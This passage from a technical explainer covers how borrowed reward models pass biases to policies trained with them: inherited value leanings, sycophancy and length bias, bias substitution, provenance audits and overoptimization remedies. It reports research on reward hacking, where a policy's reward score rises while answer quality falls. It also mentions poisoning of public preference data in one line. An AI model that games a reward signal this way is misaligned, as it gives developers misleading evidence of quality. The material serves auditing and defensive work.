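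Measuring score spread requires no labels. The borrower samples perhaps 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, puts every reward model's scores on a common scale, and compares how widely they vary within each prompt. Theory and small experiments support avoiding a reward model with very little spread, but high spread alone is not a good reason to choose one, as tests of RM-Gemma-2B by Razin and colleagues showed. The same samples can show whether scores rise with length or formatting. If they do, the forecasting study gives fairly strong evidence that the policy will move toward longer or more heavily formatted answers.

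A short training run with each remaining candidate tests the reward model, the policy and the algorithm together. The borrower should track answer length, KL divergence, skills such as coding, and a separate measure of quality, because the borrowed reward model's own score will usually rise even if the answers get worse. A trial may expose a collapse like the one with InternLM2-1.8B-Reward, if the damage starts early enough. It is less reliable for ranking the candidates that don't collapse. In the forecasting study, the order after 30 steps held for the three real replacements but reversed for the artificial edits. If two candidates are close, the borrower should continue both runs to near the planned length before choosing.

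## What does a reward model inherit from its base model and data?

Accuracy tests usually pair a good answer with a bad one, so they show little about which of two acceptable answers a reward model prefers. Some of these preferences come from the base model and others from the preference data. To separate the two sources, researchers compare reward models that have the same base model but different preference data, or the reverse. They have found many preferences in reward models' scores, but have rarely trained a policy to see whether it acquires them.

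### Freedom or love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* looks for differences in values using exhaustive token search. The researchers ask a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and have the reward model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, which finds the highest-scoring one-token answer without sampling. In an earlier study using this method, a Gemma-based reward model scored variants of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

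To measure the difference more systematically, the researchers used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "capability"), and communion words, which concern relationships ("friends", "love"). Ten public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma, scored 263 dictionary entries as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. This larger test left out the rest of the vocabulary to save computing time.

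On the "best thing" prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed on the "worst thing" prompts. This is good evidence of a difference in values, because a reward model that simply overrated certain words would rank them high on both kinds of prompt.

The effect size, Cohen's d (the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation), was 0.40–0.43. If both groups' rankings are normally distributed, a value near 0.4 means that a random ranking from one group exceeds a random one from the other about 61% of the time. The difference is also only relative, since both groups of models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens, on average. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, and the Llama-based models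 averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary covers five moral themes. On the "best thing" prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based ones did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. The differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction on both sets of prompts, so they may partly reflect how the models score those words regardless of the prompt.

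### Tracing the difference to the base models

The researchers then compared the language models behind the reward models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, by the probabilities they gave to 82 of the dictionary's nouns as answers. The same split between agency and communion appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it arose before any post-training.

They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. Rearranging the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty gives

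$$r(x,y) = \lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. Any two language models therefore define an implicit reward, the one that would turn the first model into the second.

The raw log ratio gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would write. If a token's probability rises from one in a billion to one in 100,000, the log ratio is 9.2, but if it rises from 20% to 60%, the log ratio is only 1.1. The researchers therefore multiplied the ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

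$$\tfrac12(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p).$$

The same two tokens now score about 0.00005 and 0.44. To test the measure, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, and the measure ranked all ten highest.

"Freedom" had the highest implicit reward of more than 85,000 tokens when Gemma 2 2B was the first model and Llama 3.2 3B was the second. "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size. These pairings use a single question and aren't independent, since models in a family have much in common, but they show that the difference isn't limited to the smallest models.

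### How much preference data removes the difference?

The team trained its own reward models from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with identical data and settings. When trained on 77,000 pairs from Skywork, the models differed most at the start in how they ranked agency and communion words. This gap narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps and then stopped shrinking.

The researchers repeated the training with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to mostly close it. The Skywork mix, which several developers have used for public reward models, has fewer pairs than that.

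More data may not remove inherited leanings for every base model or training method. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and the gap remained after training on more than 100,000 pairs. GRM reward models, which did well in several of the trials by Razin and colleagues, also showed a large gap between Gemma-based and Llama-based versions after training on more than 630,000 pairs. GRM training includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

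All of this evidence comes from scores and probabilities for very short answers, because the team did not train a policy. If the leanings do carry over to a trained policy, using the same base model for the policy and the reward model would not prevent this. A Llama-based reward model could pull a Gemma policy towards agency, but it could also strengthen a leaning that a Llama policy already has.

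### A preference for familiar writing

A reward model may also favour the way its base model writes. Malik and colleagues tested this by having reward models score answers from eight language models to 977 prompts. They converted the scores to ranks for each prompt, then compared how highly the Tulu-based, Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models ranked each language model's answers. Every reward model scored the same answers, so if one group ranked a language model's answers higher than the other groups did, that reflected the group's preference and not just the quality of the answers.

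Reward models built on the same base model leaned slightly but significantly towards answers from that model or its close relatives. This lean remained in comparisons between reward models trained on the same data. The preference data had a separate effect. Reward models trained on the Tulu mix, which contains answers by Tulu models, ranked Tulu's writing higher than those trained on Skywork's data did.

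Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured style in another way and found a pattern that looks more like an effect of data. They took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and calculated how typical each answer was of each of ten models. For model $m$, the measure is

$$\Delta s_m(x,y) = s_m(y\mid x) - \operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x),$$

where $s_m$ is the answer's log probability under the model, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes most of the effect of text that every model finds likely.

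The researchers correlated this measure with the scores of five reward models: three from Skywork's second series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older OpenAssistant model based on DeBERTa. The average correlation had a magnitude of only about 0.1. But all five models, including the DeBERTa one and two based on Llama, gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Similar training data might explain this, or the Qwen-like answers might really have been better.

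Any preference a reward model has for its own base model's writing is probably small. In the individual results, how typical a text was of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a correlation of 0.19 with the scores of Skywork's Llama-based model and 0.17 with those of its 8-billion-parameter Qwen-based model. For Qwen3-8B, the correlations were 0.08 and 0.06, respectively. Both studies examined only scores, so they did not test whether a policy trained with these reward models would adopt the favoured style.

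### Skills that carry over

Reward models inherit abilities as well as preferences. The table gives RewardBench 2 scores for some of the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, using the best settings found for each combination of checkpoint and data.

| Starting checkpoint | Preference data | Factuality | Math | Safety | Focus | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 74.3 | 62.3 | 81.1 | 71.3 | 63.5 |
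| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 62.9 | 60.7 | 88.0 | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Both | 73.3 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 69.1 | 64.5 | 78.4 | 76.0 | 63.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Skywork | 60.6 | 71.6 | 83.6 | 83.4 | 64.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Both | 74.7 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 75.4 | 63.9 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork | 62.5 | 66.7 | 92.0 | 92.3 | 70.5 |
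| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Both | 74.3 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 72.8 |

The data had the clearest effect on factuality and focus. For every checkpoint, the Tulu mix gave factuality scores 8 to 13 points higher than the Skywork mix, but focus scores 7 to 22 points lower. In mathematics, the base model seems to matter more. Qwen models are strong at mathematics, and two of the Qwen-based reward models scored 71.6, while one built on Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which is ten times as large, scored 69.9.

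However, a reward model doesn't automatically inherit its base model's strengths. With only the Tulu mix as training data, the Qwen-based reward model's lead over the Llama-based one in mathematics shrank to 0.6 points. Each mathematics score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so only the larger gaps are informative.

Post-training the base model also affects the reward model's scores. With both datasets, a reward model built on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B Base scored 64.9 overall, while those built on Tulu checkpoints scored 68.2 to 68.7 and the one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.8. Safety scores fell from 89.8 with the Tulu SFT checkpoint to about 86 with the later Tulu checkpoints, but scores in most other domains rose. Malik and colleagues note that the Tulu models' own abilities changed in the same way.

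These differences in benchmark scores may not lead to a better trained policy, since the Llama-based reward models barely improved the Tulu policy in PPO.

### Length, confidence, flattery and order

Fein and colleagues also tested their five reward models for biases that could train a policy to behave badly. To test for length bias, they used grade-school mathematics questions, each with a wrong solution, a correct one of similar length and a padded version of the correct one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words before padding and 477 after. A reward model that rewards correctness should score both correct versions above the wrong solution.

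The overconfidence test measured how much less often the reward model preferred a correct answer to a wrong one when a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" came before the correct answer. The sycophancy test added a wrong suggestion to the user's question and counted how often the reward model preferred an answer that agreed with the user. It used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion.

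| Reward model | Correct solution beats wrong one | Padded correct solution beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with a mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
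| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |

The DeBERTa model has the usual bias towards length, but it scores only about as well as guessing on RewardBench 2. The four newer models have the opposite problem and often score a wrong solution higher than a padded correct one. Fein and colleagues suspect that efforts to remove length bias from the training data went too far. The language model that padded the solutions might also have introduced mistakes, which would justify some of the padded solutions' lower scores.

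Preference data and training method seem to matter at least as much as the base model here. The first and fourth reward models in the table both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, but padding reduced accuracy by 7.5 points for Skywork's model and 25 points for the Allen Institute's. The Allen Institute's model also favored answers that agreed with mistaken users almost twice as often. Skywork's three models share a training method, and padding reduced their accuracy by 7.5 to 13.9 points.

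The order of options also affected accuracy. When a question listed several possible answers in a sentence, the newer reward models tended to be more accurate if the correct answer came first, while the DeBERTa model was more accurate if it came last. The size of the effect depended heavily on the subject. For Skywork's Llama-based model, the accuracy gap between first and last place was 24.3 points on mathematics questions but zero on BigBench, a varied collection of reasoning tasks.

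Fein and colleagues studied these reward models' scores and, for length, best-of-N selection, but did not train policies with them. Other experiments, including those by Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, have shown that a reward model's preference for length can carry over to a policy. There is less evidence that sycophancy or order bias in these particular reward models would carry over.

### Removing a bias from the scores

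The correction that Fein and colleagues propose works on a finished reward model, so a borrower could use it without retraining. It takes the reward model's internal state at the last token, just before the layer that produces the score. To correct length bias, for example, the developer averages this state over padded answers, subtracts the average over short ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that represents length. The correction then removes that direction from the internal state $h$ of each new answer:

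$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

If the final layer computes the score as $w^\top h + b$, the adjustment changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$, where the strength $\alpha$ is normally 1. The change is large only if the answer strongly shows the feature and the final layer uses the feature's direction $p$.

The correction raised the Allen Institute reward model's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. It also nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging in all four newer reward models. Applying the corrections for length, hedging and order together lowered the average RewardBench 2 score only from 70.1 to 69.3.

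The length correction helped much less when the reward models were used to select answers. When each model chose among 64 solutions to a mathematics problem, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. Nearly all of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, and accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points for the other four. On open-ended prompts, an AI judge that adjusted for length preferred the corrected selections for four reward models but not for the Allen Institute's.

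The method also failed to fix sycophancy, because agreeing with a user is often right. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, the correction increased how often the Allen Institute's model sided with mistaken users from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, it reduced how often the model accepted a correct suggestion from 96.3% to 27.6%. Style bias appears similarly hard to separate from quality.

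### When fixing one bias exposes another

Correcting biases one at a time can be risky, as a policy-training experiment shows. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the first reward model in the table above, to score answers. In some runs they subtracted 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

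The penalty made answers shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and less accurate on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Its accuracy on the multiple-choice MMLU test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so training alone didn't cause these changes.

This reward model had strongly penalized hedged answers in the scoring tests, yet the policy became overconfident only when the length penalty was added. A bias in the scores can evidently have little effect until something else changes how much reward the policy gets by exploiting it. Short answers also leave less room for reasoning and qualifications, which may explain part of the result. Developers who add a length penalty, as Chang and colleagues did for Rufus-Air, should probably check the policy's confidence and factual accuracy as well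 as its answer length.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has worked. A correction that succeeds, one that shifts the policy to another bias, and one that goes too far can all give identical results on those answers, even if the tester knows each answer's true reward. The differences appear only in what the optimized policy writes. None of the 30 published correction studies they reviewed reported enough evidence to rule out the two bad outcomes.

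### Race and gender in image reward models

Image generators also use reward models, which score how good a picture is or how well it fits a prompt. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) audited several popular ones with sets of pictures that differed mainly in the apparent race or gender of the person shown. Two of them, HPS and ImageReward, ranked pictures of White people highest on average, even for negative descriptions such as "dishonest". For prompts about occupations, score differences between men and women tended to follow each job's gender balance in US employment statistics.

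The researchers then tested whether these scores could change what a generator produces. To raise the reward model's score, they repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which each generator makes a picture, while keeping the generator's weights fixed. This optimizes the score more strongly than choosing among finished pictures does, but it does not train the generator.

Optimizing for PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices between images, raised the rate of sexualized or otherwise unsafe images by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 points for male ones. The prompts did not ask for such content.

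The researchers started from noise that produced a person of a chosen race and gender, then optimized the picture for a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". Of the pictures that initially showed a non-White person, 89.2% appeared to show a White person after optimization with HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward and 36.2% with CLIP, a general image-text model. When the researchers minimized the score instead, non-White subjects mostly remained non-White. The exact percentages are uncertain because an automatic classifier based on CLIP judged race and gender. Still, the contrast between maximizing and minimizing the score is strong evidence that the reward models drove the change.

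HPS is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences, so its larger shift might come from the preference data. The audit can't confirm this because it did not compare HPS with its exact starting checkpoint or retrain HPS on different data.

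## Where did a public reward model come from, and how can it be audited?

A borrower can't tell from a reward model's weights which preference data produced its scores, and so can seldom trace a fault without the developer's records. Developers usually publish part of a model's provenance (the record of its origins), such as the base model and the licence. Details about the training answers and labels are harder to find, but a borrower needs them to judge how well the reward model suits a new policy.

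The 2023 Interconnects post called on leading AI companies to let researchers query their reward models, partly so that outsiders could audit the models. Anyone can now download and query a public reward model, but auditing its training data depends on what the developer has published.

### The record a borrower needs

The record of a reward model's origin starts with the pretrained base, such as Llama 3.1 8B Base, and the post-trained checkpoint from which reward-model training began, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. "Based on Llama" is too vague because it would describe every reward model in the Tulu experiment, good or bad.

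The borrower needs to know where the prompts in the preference data came from, which language models wrote the answers, and who or what picked the better answer in each pair. Knowing which models wrote the answers helps the borrower judge how unfamiliar the new policy's answers are likely to be to the reward model. People, GPT-4 and other reward models make different kinds of labelling mistakes, and one dataset can contain labels from all three.

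The training recipe covers the loss, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the length limit and any filtering. The developer should also report which benchmarks it checked for overlap with the training data, and how. The borrower needs the exact file version, as well as the licences for the base model, the data and the finished weights, because those licences can differ.

### Tracing one popular reward model

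Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is a good case to trace because it led the published RewardBench 2 ranking and many people use it. Its model card, the page that accompanies the download, showed 50,979 downloads in one month. Skywork gives some of the record on that card, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, give much more. (This is a different team from the one behind the step-by-step search experiments.)

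*Model Card for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2* describes a reward model that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released with RewardBench 2. This model started from the same checkpoint as Skywork's.

| Part of the record | Skywork's card | Skywork's paper | Ai2's reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
| Prompt sources | Missing | Over 40 public sources, with no itemized list | Two named public datasets |
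| Answer writers | Missing | Various language models, not named | Partly traceable through the two datasets |
| Labellers | People and language models, without details | Under 20 people, named language models, and reward models | Those behind the two datasets |
| Recipe | Loss and length limit | Also learning rate, batch size and hardware | In the RewardBench 2 paper |
| Benchmark overlap | Missing | Text search against the test benchmarks | One dataset already cleaned against RewardBench |
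| Public training pairs | No | No | Yes |
| Licence for the weights | Llama 3.1 community licence | Missing | Llama 3.1 licence |

The file version comes from Hugging Face, which keeps a history of changes to each model's files.

According to the paper, Skywork built its data in two stages. In the first, people checked labels using search engines and language models. A group of language models labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked pairs as examples. This stage produced about 1 million pairs. The second stage involved no human labelling. A pair generally kept its existing label if reward models from the first stage agreed with it, and language models judged many of the others. The final training set has 26 million pairs, so at least 96% came from the second stage.

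"Human-labelled" and "AI-labelled" are therefore too coarse for a record of this kind. Liu and colleagues relabelled some of their human-verified pairs in several ways. On objective questions, language models alone agreed with the verified labels 75% of the time, compared with 81% for people without AI tools and 93% for language models guided by human-checked examples. The people who produced the verified labels could use AI tools, which may favour the last method.

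Liu and colleagues don't give the exact number of human-checked pairs. They put it below 500,000, but they also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week over roughly nine months, or about 80,000–120,000 in total. These figures are compatible, but the second implies that the number of pairs people checked is less than 0.5% of the number in the final set.

The list of labelling models also conflicts with the release date. It includes GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, but Skywork announced the finished reward models at the beginning of July on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Either the list covers labelling done after the release, or Skywork later replaced the weights. It is unclear from the card and the paper which happened.

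Even the evaluation figures differ between the model card and the paper. Skywork's earlier Llama-based reward model scores 72.1 on RM-Bench according to the card, but 64.7 according to the paper. The newer model scores 92.8 in both, so the apparent improvement is either about 21 or about 28 points.

The largest gap in the record is the data's composition. Liu and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for details, but it gives only general shares. Information seeking and coding make up 73% of the prompts, over 95% of the pairs are in English, and more than 99% contain machine-written prompts or answers. They also test about 40 public preference datasets individually, which probably overlap heavily with the sources, but they don't say how many pairs came from each source. A developer training a GLM policy, for instance, can't find out whether the reward model learned from GLM's answers.

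Skywork's code repository has no link to the training pairs either. A reader asked on the paper's Hugging Face page about releasing them, and no one had replied by May 2026.

Ai2's record is shorter but easier to use, because anyone can download both datasets and inspect them. Its reward model did worse than Skywork's on RewardBench 2 and in the sycophancy test by Fein and colleagues, but an auditor could search Ai2's training pairs for labels that reward agreement with mistaken users, which isn't possible with Skywork's.

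### How faults spread through shared data

One of Ai2's two datasets comes from Skywork. It is the second version of a set of about 80,000 pairs that Liu, Zeng and colleagues selected from existing public data (*Skywork-Reward*, 2024).

Skywork describes the selection on the card for a reward model trained on this version. It took the pairs with the best average ArmoRM scores from the synthetic Magpie datasets. For WildGuard, a safety dataset, it kept only the pairs where a preliminary reward model's scores agreed with the existing label.

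The same 80,000 pairs later became the starting point for the Skywork-Reward-V2 data, so ArmoRM's judgements helped to choose some of the data behind a reward model that doesn't descend from ArmoRM. A borrower may mistake agreement between the two models for independent confirmation. For the same reason, ArmoRM was not a completely independent gold standard for the Skywork models that Shang and colleagues tested.

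Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Checking one of these models against another may therefore miss errors that both make.

Test questions can spread in the same way. *RewardBench* (2024) listed contamination, the presence of test material in training data, as a possible limitation of the benchmark. Skywork's first preference set contained 4,957 pairs, about 6% of the set, whose prompts overlapped significantly with RewardBench's. All came from one source, Magpie Ultra, and Skywork removed them in version 0.2. A model wrote the Magpie prompts, and it may have reproduced test questions it had memorized.

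Removing the pairs did not lower the RewardBench scores. The Llama-based reward model rose from 92.5 to 93.1, and the Gemma-based one from 93.8 to 94.3. Training on a prompt doesn't by itself enable a reward model to pick the better of two new answers, so this leak probably did little to inflate the scores. A leak that included the test's answers and labels could inflate them much more.

The overlap also affected a reward model whose own training data looked unrelated. *URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B* started from the weights of Skywork's first Llama-based reward model, which Skywork tagged with the uncleaned version 0.1. The URM card lists a different public dataset, HelpSteer2, for the new training. Anyone reusing URM who checked only HelpSteer2 for RewardBench prompts would miss the exposure inherited from the Skywork model.

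Labels can be faulty too. In 2023, the data company Argilla reported that some answers in UltraFeedback had very high overall scores but strongly negative written critiques. The dataset's maintainers later corrected the scores, but copies made before then may still contain the errors. ArmoRM and WorldPM-72B-UltraFeedback were both trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it matters which version each one used when judging either model.

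Someone could also deliberately add misleading pairs to a public dataset, and any reward model trained on it might then learn from them.

### What a search for test questions can miss

Developers usually look for contamination by searching for n-grams (runs of $n$ consecutive words) that appear in both the training data and the test. Lambert recounts that, during work on Tulu 3, a search for shared runs of eight words found overlap between popular open datasets and common evaluations.

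For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues removed any pair that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. About 23% of the pairs flagged this way were false alarms. They later searched both prompts and answers for matching runs of 5 to 13 words, had a language model examine the matches, and found no further contamination.

A smaller $n$ can catch altered copies that a larger one misses, but it also matches more harmless phrases, which someone then has to sort out. Suppose every tenth word of a mathematics problem is a number, and someone copies the problem but changes all the numbers. A 13-word search finds nothing, because any run of 13 words includes a changed number. An eight-word search finds the copy, because nine unchanged words separate each number from the next. A thorough paraphrase can escape both searches.

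Benchmark developers can reduce the problem by not ranking reward models known to have trained on similar data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) does this for the leaderboard of its benchmark, MRMBench. The approach works only if developers have disclosed the models' training data.

### Documentation across Hugging Face

Projects on Hugging Face usually have incomplete records. For *Responsible AI in the OSS* (2025), Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues collected data on the platform's projects in June 2024 and identified 456,545 that were ready to use. Developers had documented an evaluation for about 15.9% of these and risks for 2.2%.

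The team then examined 7,902 open-source projects that had enough information to analyze more closely. Projects that reported an evaluation were much more likely to also document risks, even after the team controlled for factors such as a project's age and popularity. But among the 789 projects that competed on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the platform's largest ranking of language models, higher-scoring models were less likely to come with documentation of risks and limitations.

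The study covers AI models in general, so the percentages may differ for reward models. It also measures only whether documentation exists, not whether it is complete or correct. Still, it gives some reason not to treat a high rank as a sign of good documentation. Skywork's card is consistent with this, since it has a long table of benchmark scores but no section on risks.

### Tracing a dataset's features into the scores

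If the preference data are public, an auditor can measure what a reward model learned from them. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) did this for HH-RLHF, the dataset that supplied the prompts for Rufus-Air, by comparing two OpenAssistant reward models with 435 million parameters each. One was trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF.

GPT-4 Turbo marked each text in the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two were the intended targets, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, were features that a reward model might learn to reward by accident. Revel and colleagues then fitted a regression to the scores:

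$$r(x,y) = \alpha_x + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, f_\tau(y) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $f_\tau(y)$ is 1 if the text has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha_x$ accounts for whatever the two texts in a pair have in common, and $\varepsilon$ is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$, the feature's imprint, is how many points higher a text with the feature scores when the other marked features are the same.

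The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the first reward model to 2.09 in the one also trained on HH-RLHF, while the imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. By these figures, if a harmless but clumsy answer and a harmful but eloquent one were otherwise alike, the first model would score the harmless answer $0.85 + 1.40 = 2.25$ points lower than the harmful one, and the second would score it $2.09 - 0.81 = 1.28$ points higher.

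Training on HH-RLHF also brought the scores closer to the human labels, but many disagreements remained.

| Ranking before training on HH-RLHF | Ranking after | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the human label | Matches | 48% | 86% |
| Contradicts it | Matches | 26% | 74% |
| Contradicts it | Contradicts | 18% | 34% |
| Matches | Contradicts | 8% | 47% |

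The reward model contradicted the human label on 26% of the pairs, even though it had trained on this dataset. Bad labels probably explain some of these contradictions, since GPT-4 Turbo agreed with people much less often on those pairs. However, the figures overstate how often GPT-4 Turbo disagreed, because they count cases where it had no preference as disagreements. In a further test, rewriting texts in a more positive tone made the reward model more likely to contradict the human labels.

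Comparing the reward model before and after training on the dataset gives good evidence that the dataset changed what the model rewards. The individual coefficients are less certain because they depend on GPT-4 Turbo's marking, and an unmarked feature could account for part of an imprint. The reward models are also small and old by current standards.

Most borrowers can't repeat the comparison because they have only the finished reward model. Ai2's release is an exception because it includes about 70 checkpoints. Some of them share a starting checkpoint but differ in preference data, so an auditor could measure how adding Skywork's pairs changed the imprints.

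### An audit in order

The steps below run roughly from cheap to expensive, and the early ones can save a borrower from spending money on the later ones.

1. Save the weights, tokenizer, chat template and model card, along with the commit identifier, the code that Hugging Face assigns to each version. Skywork edited the card for its version 0.2 Llama model at least five times in October 2024. A saved copy makes later changes easy to detect but gives no information about how the developer trained the model.

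2. Run the developer's own example. On the V2 card, a correct answer to an arithmetic problem should score about 23 and an incorrect one about 3.6. Very different scores suggest a wrong template, a duplicated start marker or a software fault. (Skywork warns that one default setting can seriously degrade its older 27-billion-parameter model.) Matching scores show only that the installation works.

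3. Follow the chain of base models, datasets and labelling models, and look up known faults in each. This would have linked URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B to the RewardBench overlap. The borrower can also compare the reward model's weights with those of its claimed starting checkpoint, since fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. Neither check can find a dataset that the developer left out of the record.

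4. Search the training pairs for benchmark prompts and for the borrower's own test prompts. The search finds copied text and light edits, but often misses paraphrases.

5. Draw a random sample of training pairs and have people relabel it. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of pairs, but only a 3% chance if the fault affects 1 in 10,000. Even a clean sample can't rule out rare faults or deliberate tampering.

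6. Mark features in a varied set of answers and fit a regression like the one in SEAL. This needs only the finished reward model, and can reveal a preference for confident or cheerful answers, for example. It finds only features that somebody thought to mark. Without a comparison checkpoint, it can't show whether a preference came from the base model or the data.

7. Test the reward model on prompts written after its release, and then on the borrower's own policy. New prompts largely rule out contamination, which is why Malik and colleagues used unreleased ones. The test can still miss failures on kinds of prompts that it doesn't include.

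A borrower can't carry out steps 4 and 5 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B because its 26 million training pairs aren't public. Searching the public datasets that Liu and colleagues tested would be a partial substitute, but it wouldn't show which pairs survived the filtering or how Skywork changed their labels. A good result on new prompts makes contamination less of a concern, but it doesn't show whether every source's licence allowed this use. A borrower who needs to know that should ask Skywork for the list of sources or choose a reward model with public data, even if its benchmark score is lower.

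## What reduces the damage when a reward model must be borrowed?

A borrower who has only a finished reward model can limit how much it changes the policy, but can do little to correct the reward model's mistakes. A borrower who also has the training data can train a replacement from the policy's own checkpoint. One who can label new answers can train a reward model to recognize the mistakes this policy makes, which addresses the mismatch between reward model and policy most directly.

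Researchers developed most of the known remedies in experiments where the reward model had learned from the policy's own early answers and became unreliable as training changed those answers. A borrowed reward model may already be unreliable before training begins, and a remedy that treats the starting policy's answers as normal can miss these errors.

### Holding the policy back

Most RLHF software already includes a KL penalty, so strengthening it takes no extra work. But a mismatched reward model may need a much stronger penalty. In the earlier apology example, a reward model overrated apologetic answers by 3 points, and apologies made up 1% of policy A's answers and 10% of policy B's. To keep them below 20% after ideal training, the KL weight $\lambda$ has to be about 0.94 for A and 3.7 for B. The stronger penalty also limits real improvement. If one answer deserves 1 point more than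 another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by 2.9 when $\lambda$ is 0.94, but only by 1.3 when $\lambda$ is 3.7.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) had to raise the KL weight to 0.2 to stop overoptimization when using PPO with a single reward model. The higher weight noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Early stopping keeps a checkpoint from before the damage. It requires a measure of quality other than the reward model's score, such as a trusted judge's comparisons of each checkpoint's answers with the original policy's. With 300 comparisons per checkpoint, the win rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a collapse but not to find the exact peak. If training against the reward model lowers quality from the start, the best checkpoint may be the original policy.

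A borrower can also correct a known flaw. Chang and colleagues used a length penalty for Rufus-Air, and Fein and colleagues removed a bias from the scores. These corrections don't address flaws that nobody has identified, and suppressing one bias can push the policy towards another.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

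$$\bar r - c\cdot\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose an answer deserves 1 point, and four reward models give it 1 but the fifth gives it 6. The mean is 2, the lowest score is 1, and the third method gives $2 - 0.5\times4 = 0$ when $c = 0.5$. If all five reward models give the answer 6, all three methods give it 6 as well.

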